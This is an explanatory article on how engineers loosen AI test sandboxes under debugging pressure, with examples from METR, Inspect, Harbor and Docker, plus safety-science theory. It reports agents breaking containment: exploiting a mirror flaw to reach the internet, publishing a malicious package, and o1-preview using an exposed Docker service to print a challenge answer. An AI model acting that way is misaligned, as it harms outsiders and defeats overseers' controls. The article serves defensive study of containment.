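# Debugging pressure and the loosening of containment during AI testing

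## What debugging pressure is and how it differs from other causes of weak containment

Debugging pressure is the temptation to remove a restriction because that is the fastest way to get a failing system running. Suppose a program stops because a rule blocks its access to a file, a password or a network connection. The person responsible for the program can work out exactly what it needs and allow that, or can switch the rule off. This choice comes up wherever computers have access controls, but it matters especially when testing AI, because the restrictions protect outsiders from a system whose abilities the testers do not yet know.

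### Agents, evaluations and sandboxes

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. AI companies evaluate their own models, and outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also evaluate them. In the cybersecurity tests that AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes, an agent receives a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network, and works on it without human help.

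The agent needs a computer to work on, so testers run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that they can discard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual machines in the cloud that carry out the model's actions, such as editing a slide presentation, while limiting the code it can run and its effects on the outside world. Containment is the broader term for all the limits on what a tested system can reach or change, whether the network, files, credentials (passwords and access keys) or the host machine on which the sandbox runs.

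Much of the difficulty comes from outbound access, a sandboxed system's ability to open connections to other networks, including the internet. Programmers build software largely out of packages, ready-made components that other people publish in public registries, so an agent that cannot fetch packages cannot do many ordinary programming tasks. One solution is an allowlist, which permits only the destinations or actions on it. Another is a package mirror, an internal server that supplies packages so that the sandbox does not have to contact public sources. OpenAI used mirrors in its research environment before July 2026, partly to reduce direct contact with the outside and partly for reliability. The strictness of its rules varied by task. Some tasks were meant to run with no internet or tools, while others needed limited browsing or package installation.

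All these arrangements rest on the rule of least privilege, under which a program or person gets only the access the task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper on computer security, define a permission as a particular form of allowed access, so permission to read a file is separate from permission to write to it. Least privilege therefore limits both what a program can touch and what it can do to it. In practice nobody knows beforehand everything a task will need, so engineers who follow the rule strictly learn what they left out when something fails. Following the rule thus regularly creates the situation in which debugging pressure arises.

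### A package that will not download

Suppose an engineer leaves a programming evaluation running overnight. By morning, every run has failed because the sandbox blocked the connection when the agent tried to install a package. A colleague is waiting for the results. The engineer has at least four ways to get the test running.

| Change | Does the package install? | What else the agent can now reach |
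|---|---|---|
| Put the package on the internal mirror | Yes | Nothing outside |
| Add one address to the allowlist | Yes | Whatever else that address offers |
| Allow all outbound web traffic | Yes | Almost any public website |
| Turn off network filtering | Yes | Anything the host machine can reach, possibly including internal systems |

The middle column, which is the one the engineer checks, is the same in every row. The first two changes are narrow exceptions, or nearly so, which permit only the action that was blocked. The last two are broad grants, which permit that action along with much else. Engineers also need to know less to make a broad grant. A package often depends on other packages, which may be held at other addresses, so an engineer who allows one address may meet a new refusal twenty minutes later, and another after that. Opening the network stops these refusals without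 anyone having to learn what the task required.

An exception for even a single address can allow more than the engineer intended, because a public package registry accepts uploads as well as downloads. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which an agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. A narrow exception would have to allow downloads and block uploads.

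Administrators of ordinary servers face the same choice. *Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, adapts a real case from the Apache web server. Alice, a volunteer, needs to read one year's applications, but only staff can access the directory that holds them. The safer fix is to add a rule for that year's folder. Letting Alice read every year's applications is easier because it takes no new rule, and an administrator who misunderstands her role might add her to the staff group, which would let her see everything staff can see. Alice gets the files she needs in all three cases, so she has no reason to complain.

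### Missing access and excess access

The example depends on missing permissions causing an error at once, while excess permissions cause none until something goes wrong. Shen and colleagues observe that users contact administrators when the system denies them access but rarely notice, let alone report, having too much. Shen writes in a doctoral dissertation, *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis*, that excess access may go unnoticed until a security incident.

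Saltzer and Schroeder had made much the same point about the design of security mechanisms, in a passage that the Shostack + Friends Blog reproduces. A mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to refuse access, so people find it quickly, whereas a mistake in one that lists what to exclude tends to allow access, a failure that "may go unnoticed in normal use". They concluded that systems should refuse by default. That is sound advice, but it also turns each omission into a visible failure, which gives somebody a reason to widen access.

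Managers can also count the delays that tighter security causes, but nobody can put a comparable figure on the risk from an open connection that no agent has used yet. OpenAI wrote that meeting higher security standards in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

None of this establishes how often engineers choose the broad grant. Suppose engineers granted too little access as often as too much. Users would report missing access within hours and someone would correct it, but the excess access would stay. After a few years, nearly all the remaining mistakes would be excess permissions. Debugging pressure would therefore produce a system full of unneeded access, but so would carelessness if people corrected only the errors they could see.

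### Four routes to weak containment

An unwanted internet connection in a sandbox looks the same whatever caused it. There are four main causes: someone widened access to fix a failure, someone granted it by design, someone left it open by mistake, or the model broke a barrier. Debugging pressure leads to the first. The published accounts of the 2026 testing incidents document the other three much more clearly.

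Testers sometimes decide in advance to grant access as part of a test's design. In the tests it reported in August 2026, AISI deliberately gave agents open internet access so that they could download tools and so that the results would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. Some of the agents then took action against real people and organisations. Many repairs have a similar motive to letting agents download tools, and a standing policy like this may well begin as a repair. But a case counts as access by design unless a record shows that a failure prompted it. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

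When access is left open by mistake, the people in charge believe it is restricted. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told its agents that they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration in the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes four incidents to this cause, one more than Anthropic had first found. Irregular said it had "unintentionally" provided the access, according to CyberScoop.

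A broken barrier differs from both because the restriction exists and the agent defeats it. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI reached the public internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the company's package mirror. Routes can also combine, as they did in this case, where OpenAI had deliberately granted access to the mirror.

The companies make some of these distinctions themselves. Anthropic contrasts the open path that its own models took with the novel vulnerability that OpenAI's models exploited, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates the misconfigured access at its partner from the access that AISI gave deliberately. These distinctions matter in practice because checking the network before a run would catch a connection left open by mistake, but not one that an engineer opens later to clear an error.

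### What would show that a repair was the cause

An investigator needs evidence of both sequence and motive to place a case on the repair route. A restriction must have caused a failure, and someone must then have widened access in order to clear that failure. A change log, the dated record of who altered which setting, can establish the sequence. It is weak evidence of motive, since an engineer may change a network rule an hour after a failed test for an unrelated reason. A ticket, an engineer's written request for a fix, often states the purpose, as in "installation blocked, please open the network." Interviews can add details missing from both, such as whether the engineer considered a narrower exception and meant to reverse the change afterwards. But people interviewed after an incident have reasons to remember selectively, so an interview is most useful alongside a log.

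Anthropic's account of July 2026 describes no such sequence. It attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. "Misconfiguration" could mean a setting that nobody ever made, or one that somebody loosened to get past an error and then forgot. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. His statement suggests the first meaning, so counting these incidents as examples of debugging pressure would be guesswork.

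### Why the habit costs more with capable agents

A conventional program contacts the addresses written into its code. If an engineer opens the whole network to let it fetch one file, it will normally fetch the file and ignore the rest. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, and AISI notes that agents explore routes their operators did not intend. In its July tests, OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. OpenAI reported that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, whereas a newer model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside it. Engineers who developed their working habits with the earlier models did so when most excess access went unused.

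When a restriction blocks a task, the engineer, who has the authority to remove it, may be tempted to do so, and the agent may look for its own way around it. In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which linked to online files even though the sandbox blocked internet access. The agent tried to get internet access for itself but failed.

A few clean runs after a repair are weak evidence that the repair is safe, because misuse can be too rare to appear in them. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, of which six led to unauthorised access to real systems. If an agent misuses an open connection with probability *p* in each run, and runs are independent, the chance of at least one misuse in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At one in 20,000, an engineer who widens access and watches ten runs has a 0.05% chance of seeing any misuse, while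 a programme of 100,000 runs has a more than 99% chance of at least one. Real runs are not independent, and rates vary enormously with the task and the model. AISI, for example, found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs.

Tighter containment may increase debugging pressure. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes a move to offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. An offline environment must already contain everything a task needs, so anything its builders forgot will cause a failure that somebody must repair.

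### Kinds of evidence

Theories from safety science and computer security can explain why a series of sensible repairs would tend to widen access, but not how often this happens. Studies of engineers come closest to showing the cause, because researchers can examine the denied request, the repair and sometimes the reasoning together. *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017) took this approach. Shen and colleagues report that 38.1% of the cases in that study introduced a security misconfiguration. The study's participants administered conventional systems, so applying the result to AI laboratories requires further inference.

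Measurements of deployed permissions show how much unneeded access exists, on a larger scale than any interview study can. They don't show how that access arose, and it could have come from carelessness, permissive defaults or old repairs. Incident reports do describe how it arose and occasionally state the motive, but their writers choose what to disclose and cover only cases that went wrong. A repair that opened a network for a year without consequence will not appear in them.

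## Which restrictions get loosened in agent test infrastructure

Engineers can loosen many sandbox restrictions, including limits on network access and the requirement that a person approve an agent's actions. Much of the software that controls these restrictions is public, and its documentation describes common failures, the exceptions engineers can make, and the scope of each exception.

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes add-ons released in August 2025 for Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation framework. It classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools a model can use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping to the host machine or compromising it, and network isolation controls what the model can contact. Engineers can also loosen time limits, safety filters and human checks, which fall outside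 the three axes.

| Restriction | Failure that prompts a change | Narrow exception | Broad grant | What the broad grant newly exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound access and allowlists | A download fails | Allow downloads from one named host, for one task | Allow every destination | Public websites, where an agent can look up answers, upload data or attack outsiders |
| Package mirror | The mirror lacks a package | Add the package | Let the mirror fetch from any address | An indirect route to the internet |
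| Credentials | A service refuses a login | Issue a short-lived, read-only credential for one task | Share one credential among all tasks | Everything the credential opens, to every agent |
| Container privileges | The system refuses an operation | Grant the one permission needed | Run the container in privileged mode | The host's kernel and devices |
| Host folders | A task cannot read or write a file | Copy the file in, or share its folder read-only | Share the folder with write access | Files outside the sandbox, possibly including the settings of later tests |
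| Container-management service | An agent cannot build or start a container | Run a separate service inside the sandbox | Connect the sandbox to the host's service | Control of the host and its other containers |
| Time and resource limits | Tasks time out or run out of memory | Raise the limit for those tasks | Raise it for every task | More time to explore, and less capacity for other work |
| Safety classifiers | A filter blocks a legitimate test | Exempt that test | Turn the filter off for all research | Harmful assistance in runs that never needed the exemption |
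| Human approval | Runs stall while waiting for a person | Approve one type of harmless action in advance | Approve everything automatically | Irreversible actions that nobody has checked |

### Network access and credentials

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs tests on a platform called Hawk, where every sandbox starts without internet access. METR's *Isolation Levels* describes two settings. At the strict level, whoever launches a set of evaluations lists the hosts that its sandboxes may reach. At the standard level, each task's configuration sets the access.

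The strict list accepts only exact host names, so engineers can easily leave one out. A download from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, needs two hosts that the site's short address does not cover, according to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*. Hawk gives no error of its own when a host is missing, so the engineer sees only failed connections inside the tests. The engineer can avoid searching for the missing host by replacing the whole list with an asterisk, which allows every destination.

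The asterisk also removes protections unrelated to the missing host. By default, Hawk passes requests to named hosts through a proxy, an intermediary program that logs them and accepts only the types of request used for fetching. An agent can therefore download from a package registry but cannot publish to it in the usual way. In most configurations the asterisk bypasses the proxy, which removes both the log and the ban on uploads. METR points out that even with named hosts, an agent can send out some data by putting it in the address of a page it fetches.

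A network exception may also cover more containers than the engineer intended. One sandbox can hold several containers, such as one for the agent and another for a server the agent must attack. At Hawk's standard level, opening the internet for one container opens it for all the others, except any that the configuration explicitly cuts off. Web search is even harder to confine because some model providers run it on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules do not apply. METR advises treating it as network access. On deployments that restrict these tools, an engineer can lift the restriction only for a whole set of evaluations, because all the tasks in the set share one access token.

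Exceptions can also be limited in time. Harbor, an open-source framework that runs the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, lets task authors set different network rules for different phases. They can open the network during agent installation, restrict it to the model provider's address while the agent works, and close it for grading. According to Harbor's *Network Policy*, Harbor does not start the trial if the chosen sandbox service cannot enforce the requested rule.

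A package mirror is a program with its own internet connection, so allowing access to it is a broader exception than it looks. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) says that everything on an allowlist "brings its own reach with it". An agent that takes control of the mirror can reach anything the mirror can, so limiting the mirror to the registries it serves matters as much as limiting the sandbox to the mirror. Credentials raise a similar problem. OpenAI gave many agents the same login for its mirror, which was an easy way to give them all access to packages. Hawk's proxy can instead attach a credential to approved requests after they leave the sandbox, so the agent never holds it.

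### Access to the host machine

Many sandboxes are containers, which are isolated environments that share the host's kernel (the core of its operating system). Containers start quickly and use few resources, but their isolation depends on settings that an engineer can change. Missing files and refused operations are common problems in tests, and giving the container more access to the host often fixes them.

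Inspect blocks containers from writing to folders on the host. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that even an agent confined to one shared folder might rewrite the configuration file stored there and give later tests unintended privileges. The safer options are to copy the files into the sandbox or share the folder read-only. Engineers can override the block with a setting that has "unsafe" in its name, but it applies to every container in the configuration file, including those that didn't need it.

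Agents that develop software sometimes need to build and run containers, which requires a container-management service such as Docker. KubeOpenCode, a tool for running coding agents, offers a privileged container, which has full access to the host's kernel, as one option. KubeOpenCode's *Docker in Docker (DinD)* calls this "the simplest approach" and restricts it to development and testing. That restriction offers little reassurance when the agent being tested may try to escape, though it makes sense for ordinary software, which runs harmless code in tests and faces attackers in production.

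Another shortcut is to connect the sandbox to the host's Docker service. OpenHands, a maker of coding agents, says this can give the sandbox effective control of the host. AI-Jail, a sandboxing tool, made the connection automatically until July 2026, when a user reported it as an escape route. The next version made the connection only if users asked for it, according to AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026).

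OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from 2024, describes a hacking exercise in which o1-preview had to break into a container and retrieve a piece of text. A bug prevented the container from starting. The model scanned the network for it and found that a misconfiguration had left the host's Docker service accessible. It briefly tried to repair the container, then used the service to start an altered copy that printed the answer. OpenAI described the behaviour as benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expected, and said that its security did not depend on the container or the virtual machine around it. The access was left open by mistake, though the system card does not explain how the misconfiguration arose. The model itself did the debugging, and it used far more access than the exercise was meant to give.

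Some platforms never grant the broadest permissions. Hawk, for example, refuses privileged containers and shared host folders at both of its isolation levels. It makes an exception for containers that need a graphics processor, which its stronger isolation does not support. Those containers move to ordinary isolation, where they share the host's kernel, while the sandbox's other containers stay where they were. METR suggests compensating with tighter controls, such as blocking internet access or requiring human approval.

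### Limits, filters and approval

Time and memory limits mainly control cost, so raising them may not feel like a security decision, and there can be strong reasons to do it. AISBench is an evaluation toolkit that can run Terminal-Bench 2 through Harbor. It prints a sample result in which 52 of 74 trials timed out, 13 of them during agent setup, and the average score was 0.045 out of 1. AISBench's *Harbor Terminal-Bench* does not explain the timeouts, but a result like that is little use for judging a model. The toolkit has a single multiplier that lengthens the time limit for every task.

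Longer runs also give an agent more opportunity to explore. In its July 2026 evaluations, OpenAI found that a model was more likely to probe its sandbox the longer it could work. A generous time limit is much riskier when the sandbox is open and the agent is stuck than when the sandbox is closed and the agent stays on task.

Raising a memory limit in Inspect can accidentally give the agent internet access. If the engineer supplies no Docker configuration file, Inspect generates one that disables networking. An engineer who needs to change the memory limit may write a custom file, which replaces the generated one. Docker allows outbound internet access by default, so the agent gets it unless the custom file also disables networking. UK AISI warns about this in its documentation. It would count here as access left open by mistake, even though a repair caused it, because the engineer did not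 open the network to fix a failure.

Safety classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests or answers, present a different problem because they can interfere with the measurement. A test of hacking ability measures little if a filter stops the model from hacking. OpenAI therefore deliberately ran its cybersecurity evaluations without the filters it uses in its products. It also says that research workloads in general often lack these safeguards. A narrow exception would cover only the evaluations that the filters would spoil.

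Human approval is the easiest restriction to give up, since an agent that stops to ask permission cannot run overnight. Docker runs agents in its sandboxes with permission prompts turned off by default, on the principle that "The sandbox is the safety, not the prompt". This is reasonable while the sandbox stays closed, but if an engineer later opens the network to fix a download, the team loses the protection that justified removing the prompts. METR treats isolation and approval as complementary, with isolation limiting where an agent can go and approval limiting what it does there. OpenAI's coding product offers a review mode between full approval and none, in which a second model checks only the actions that need elevated permissions.

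### A benchmark of 100 tasks

Suppose a team runs a benchmark of 100 tasks in a closed sandbox. The agent has no network access, an ordinary user account, no access to host folders and ten minutes for each task. On the first run, the agent gets a fair attempt at 63 tasks. The other 37 fail because of the environment: 20 lack a package, 9 hit a file-permission error and 8 time out.

The engineer starts with the packages. Adding the main Python registry to the allowlist fixes 12 tasks, but the other 8 need files from elsewhere, so the engineer allows all outbound traffic. That fixes the 8 and also 3 of the timeouts, which turn out to have been caused by the sandbox blocking a connection. The benchmark now runs 86 tasks properly.

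The engineer then fixes 6 of the 9 permission errors by running the agent as root, the account with full control inside the container. The other 3 need a dataset stored on the host, so the engineer shares its folder with write access. Now 95 tasks run, but the other 5 still time out. The engineer raises the time limit to an hour for the whole benchmark, and all 100 tasks run.

| Setting | Final configuration, for all 100 tasks | What the tasks needed |
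|---|---|---|
| Outbound access | Every public address | One registry, for 4 tasks |
| User account | Root | Write access to one folder in the container, for 6 tasks |
| Host folder | Read and write | Read only, for 3 tasks |
| Time limit | 60 minutes | Up to 40 minutes, for 5 tasks |

Only 4 of the 20 package tasks needed a live connection, because installing software was part of those tasks. For the other 16, the engineer could have put the packages into the container image, the stored copy from which each container starts. The 3 tasks that were waiting for a connection needed it to check for software updates, and the engineer could have turned that check off.

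Applying four settings to 100 tasks makes 400 grants. Only 18 of them met any need, and all 18 gave more than the task required. The rest were unnecessary, including all four given to each of the 63 tasks that had worked from the start.

The engineer had a good reason to choose broad repairs, because they took five edits, while narrow ones would have required reading the logs of 37 tasks to learn what each one lacked. Building packages into images also takes up a lot of storage. The prepared images that AISBench supplies for Terminal-Bench 2, which avoid repeated installation, come to 48.5 or 71.43 gigabytes compressed, depending on the type of processor.

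The combination is riskier than any of the repairs alone. An agent with write access to the host folder could damage the dataset, but it would also need network access to send the dataset anywhere. The final configuration allows both. It also undermines the results, since an agent with internet access may find the answers online. Harbor gives this kind of cheating, along with security, as a reason to restrict a task's network. The team can no longer compare its new scores with those from the first run, even on the 63 tasks that needed no repair.

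### How a temporary change persists

Suppose an engineer temporarily opens network access for a benchmark, planning to close it after the first successful run. Before then, a colleague copies the benchmark's folder to start a new one. Inspect automatically uses a Docker configuration file that it finds in a task's folder, so the new benchmark gets the same network access. A reviewer may miss this, because a custom file can allow internet access just by omitting the line that turns networking off.

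Container images carry permissions in the same way, because an image can specify which user its commands run as. If somebody set that user to root to clear a permission error, every benchmark built on the image gives the agent root access unless the benchmark's author chooses another user. Engineers can also keep a container after a test to find out what went wrong. Inspect supports this with a single option, and the container then remains until somebody removes it.

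Templates can spread a setting to future tasks. Harbor lets authors fill in a new task's configuration from a template file, which can include default settings. If a template had internet access turned on, every task created from it would have internet access too, and it would look as if each task's author had requested it.

Editing a shared configuration file can loosen restrictions for several benchmarks at once. AISBench tells people who install its toolkit inside a container to edit the base Docker configuration that comes with Harbor. They must add a line, marked "required", that connects test containers directly to the host's network. Users who connect to the host's Docker service must also turn off a filter on the requests that programs can make to the kernel. Because the file belongs to the installed copy of Harbor, the change affects other Docker-based benchmarks that run from the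 same installation, whatever their tasks need. AISBench documents these broad permissions as a way to make the system run, but it does not describe the failure that led to them, so the example falls just short of a proven case of debugging pressure.

Saved account settings can have the same effect. Docker's cloud sandboxes apply a policy called "Open" by default and keep that choice for future launches. A destination is reachable if any policy allows it and none explicitly blocks it, so adding a stricter allowlist restricts nothing unless the engineer also turns off the Open policy.

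Many sandbox products also allow network access by default, which makes it hard to tell whether someone opened the network to fix a problem or never restricted it. E2B's sandboxes have outbound internet access unless the customer disables it, and Vercel's start with unrestricted access so that users can install packages. Harbor defaults to a public network, according to Tensorlake, another sandbox provider.

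Settings may change again when a benchmark moves to another framework. According to Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, software that runs Harbor tasks in Inspect overwrites the limits in the task's Docker file with Harbor's resource settings and ignores Harbor's time limit for the agent. Even if a team restores every limit in the original benchmark, one of them may have no effect after the move.

Strict defaults also persist, and they can cause failures. If the operator of a Hawk installation makes the strict level the default, Hawk rejects any task that requests internet access for itself. To run such a task, the engineer can list the hosts it needs or add one line that returns the whole set of evaluations to the standard level. A task cannot have a weaker level than the set it belongs to, so to lower the level for one task out of 100, the engineer must move it into a separate set, or lower the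 level for the whole set and mark the other 99 tasks as strict.

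## Why repairs tend to widen access: theory from safety science and computer security

The engineer who repaired the 100-task benchmark weakened its containment without ever deciding to, through a series of edits that each fixed a fault. Researchers who study industrial accidents have spent decades on this pattern, in which reasonable local changes add up to an unsafe system. Computer security researchers have approached it by asking why people work around protections. None of the main theories is about AI, so applying them to test infrastructure takes some inference.

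### Pressure towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, describes work in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically beyond one boundary, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond another, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Workers have some freedom inside this space because instructions don't settle every detail of a job. They try different ways of working, and Rasmussen compares the resulting variation to the random movement of molecules in a gas.

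Two pressures together push work towards the safety boundary, even if nobody wants that. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure, and workers look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from an unacceptable workload. A safety campaign can counter these pressures, but Rasmussen warns that it works only as long as somebody keeps it up.

A blocked test creates both pressures because it delays results and leaves someone with logs to read. Granting broad access relieves both. If Rasmussen is right, a team whose tests keep failing will make more broad repairs as a deadline approaches, even if its members and written rules stay the same. Broad repairs should be rarer where a narrow repair is just as quick.

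Having several layers of protection can hide the movement. Rasmussen points out that when one of several defences fails, nothing visible happens, so people may not notice. The safety of one person's shortcut also depends on whether other people have kept their own defences intact. Suppose one engineer lets an agent run as root because the network is closed, and a month later another opens the network, believing the agent has only an ordinary account. Each decision was reasonable given what that engineer believed about the system. Rasmussen found a similar pattern behind the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and schedule had each tried to save money or time in their own area, and none could see the combined effect.

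### How an exception becomes a precedent

Rasmussen's model explains why work moves in one direction, but not why experienced people who repeatedly see a problem fail to stop it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined this question at NASA, whose space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets.

For years, NASA's engineers found damaged O-rings after flights. According to *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), they first treated the damage as a sign of danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard for tolerable damage. When the next flight succeeded, the decision became a precedent, and over time the engineers accepted more and more erosion. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

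Little of what led to the Challenger accident involved breaking rules. Vaughan found that a waiver at NASA was a signed document that managers issued after an extra review and an engineering assessment. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had thought a manager ignored a formal launch constraint by waiving it before several flights. Senior reviewers also depended on the project's own engineers for information. The lowest level of review received thick packages of charts, while the top level received two pages, covered in ten minutes.

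On a test team, the first request to open the network might prompt a long discussion and a carefully written ticket. If nothing goes wrong, the next engineer can cite the ticket instead of repeating the discussion. By the fifth benchmark, the team treats an open network as the normal way to install packages. An approval process would not necessarily prevent this, since each approval makes the next one easier to justify. Test teams also accumulate clean runs much faster than NASA accumulated shuttle flights. Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that NASA had launched shuttles 24 times without losing one before Challenger, and a test team can have that many uneventful runs in a morning.

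NASA stopped flights when it saw a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. Vaughan argues that people normalized problems whose signals were ambiguous. A flight with damage might be followed by one without, or the damage might have a cause that seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as expected. A test team might likewise halt everything if an agent attacked an outside company, yet ignore a few unexplained outbound connections that appear in every log.

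### When practice departs from the written rules

In 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 peacekeepers. Scott Snook, an army officer, attributed the accident partly to "practical drift", his term for the slow, steady separation of practice from written procedure. ISHN's *Catch the invisible drift* explains Snook's theory that people adjust a plan to the conditions they meet, and that these adjustments gradually replace the plan.

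At NASA, everyone involved knew about the O-ring damage. Practical drift is more worrying when people believe different things about the same system. For example, a team's policy might say that sandboxes have no internet access, although most of its benchmarks now have it because engineers copied an old configuration. The engineers who run those benchmarks know this and allow for it. A newcomer who has read only the policy could launch a hacking evaluation in the same environment, believing it is offline. The written policy adds to the risk by giving the newcomer a reason not to check.

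Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, argues that people must divide limited time between preparing an action and carrying it out, and cannot maximise both efficiency and thoroughness. In slides on this trade-off, Hollnagel (2010) says that people who are too thorough may miss new events or have too little time left to act, while people who are too concerned with efficiency may overlook preconditions and look only for the results they expect.

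An engineer facing 37 failed tests might therefore investigate the first few thoroughly and apply the same fix to the rest. That usually works, because similar errors often have the same cause. Hollnagel's account also explains why the engineer checks only for the expected result, an installed package. It is the most sympathetic to the engineer, since a team that fully investigated every failure might never finish an evaluation.

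### Why secure designs create pressure of their own

Computer security helps explain why the safe repair is often the harder one. Three of the eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder proposed in 1975 bear directly on repairs. One is least privilege, which they valued because it limits the damage an error can do and helps investigators afterwards. Investigators need to check only one program if no other could have misused a permission, whereas a permission covering a whole benchmark requires them to check every task in it.

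Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access by default. A designer should have to justify making something accessible, but not keeping it closed.

A broad repair reverses this in practice. Once the network is open and the tests run, anyone who wants to close it must show that nothing will break. Few people can show that, because an open network produces no list of the connections a task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder also recognised that withdrawing access immediately may severely disrupt someone using it. An engineer who closes an old exception risks causing the next failure and being blamed for it, but faces no immediate consequence for leaving the exception in place.

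The third principle, psychological acceptability, means that protections should be easy enough for people to apply correctly as a matter of routine. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users make mistakes when they must translate what they want into a very different language. An engineer who wants to "let this task download a model" must translate that into exact host names for METR's strict list, and an asterisk is much easier to write. Least privilege therefore conflicts with psychological acceptability, and can encourage broad grants, unless somebody builds a simple way to express narrow requests.

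People may also run out of willingness to take the harder route. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended heavily on what they personally stood to gain or lose. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance declines, and that employers should save employees' limited effort for the most important rules. In *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) analysed interviews with 126 employees and again found that people saw security as conflicting with productive work.

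This evidence comes from employees describing their own behaviour, and the first study was small. Still, the idea leads to a prediction that the accident theories make less clearly. The same engineer could make careful, narrow repairs on Monday and open the network on Friday without any change of attitude, because other restrictions had used up their patience during the week. A pointless restriction would then weaken useful ones, because complying with it uses up effort that people need for the others.

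### A simple model of standing grants

None of these theories supplies numbers, but a little arithmetic shows how modest pressure could leave a lot of access open. Suppose a team has 20 blocked runs a month and repairs one in ten with a broad grant, so two new broad grants arrive each month. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the average number in force at once:

standing grants = new grants per month × average life in months

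If two new grants are made each month and each lasts ten months, an average of 2 × 10 = 20 are in force at once. If each lasts a quarter of a month, about a week, the average is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which means one grant is in force half the time, provided grants do not overlap. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any laboratory.

The calculation assumes that the arrival rate and the average life stay steady over a long period, and that somebody eventually removes every grant. Grants need not arrive at regular intervals or last equally long. A team that starts with no grants and keeps each one for exactly ten months reaches 20 after ten months. If nobody ever removes a grant, the total keeps rising by 24 a year.

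Even if engineers forget only a few access grants, those can make up most of the grants open at any time. Suppose a team makes two grants a month, and 19 out of 20 expire after about a week, but engineers forget the other one and leave it open for five years. The average grant then lasts about 3.2 months, so about 6.5 are open at once. Six of those are forgotten ones, even though 95% of the team's grants end within about a week.

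Expiry also achieves little if engineers keep renewing the same broad grant because they still need access. If 20 such grants are each renewed every quarter of a month, the team issues 80 grants a month and still has 80 × 0.25 = 20 in force. The number of broad grants falls only when a need ends or somebody replaces a broad grant with a narrow one.

The assumption that one repair in ten is broad is the most doubtful. If Beautement and colleagues are right about a threshold, the share of broad repairs should rise with the number of failures. Suppose the team has the patience for 18 narrow repairs a month and makes any further repairs broadly. With 20 blocked runs a month, it makes two broad grants, as before. With 40, it makes 22, and if each grant lasts ten months, 220 are eventually in force at once. Doubling the failures therefore multiplies the standing grants by eleven, while reducing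 the failures to 18 would eliminate new broad grants. Real people are unlikely to have such a sharp limit, but the example shows why a month with unusually many failures could matter more than several ordinary months.

The number of access grants is only a rough guide to risk. One grant of full internet access may expose far more than a dozen grants to shared folders, and several overlapping grants may expose little more than one of them alone.

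### Problems with the theories

Drift is easy to see in hindsight, because any system that has run for years has a history of small relaxations, and after an accident an investigator can pick out the ones that led to it. Vaughan's research includes examples of hindsight misleading people. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, found the words "acceptable risk" in documents about the boosters and likened NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words in documents about other parts of the shuttle, where they showed that engineers had completed a required assessment. The commission also reported that a 1977 memo had called the booster design unacceptable. Its author had actually written that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and later helped make some of the changes the memo listed.

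A ticket reading "network opened, risk accepted" would also look damning after a security breach, though it might have been routine when someone wrote it.

Vaughan tried to avoid hindsight bias by reconstructing the booster decisions from 1977 to 1985 in order, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. This is a good but incomplete answer to the charge of hindsight, because more than 700 shuttle parts had the same official risk category as the boosters, and researchers took an interest in the O-rings because they failed. Software teams can test for drift more easily by counting their standing access grants every month, before anything has gone wrong, and checking whether the number grows faster than the number of tasks that need them.

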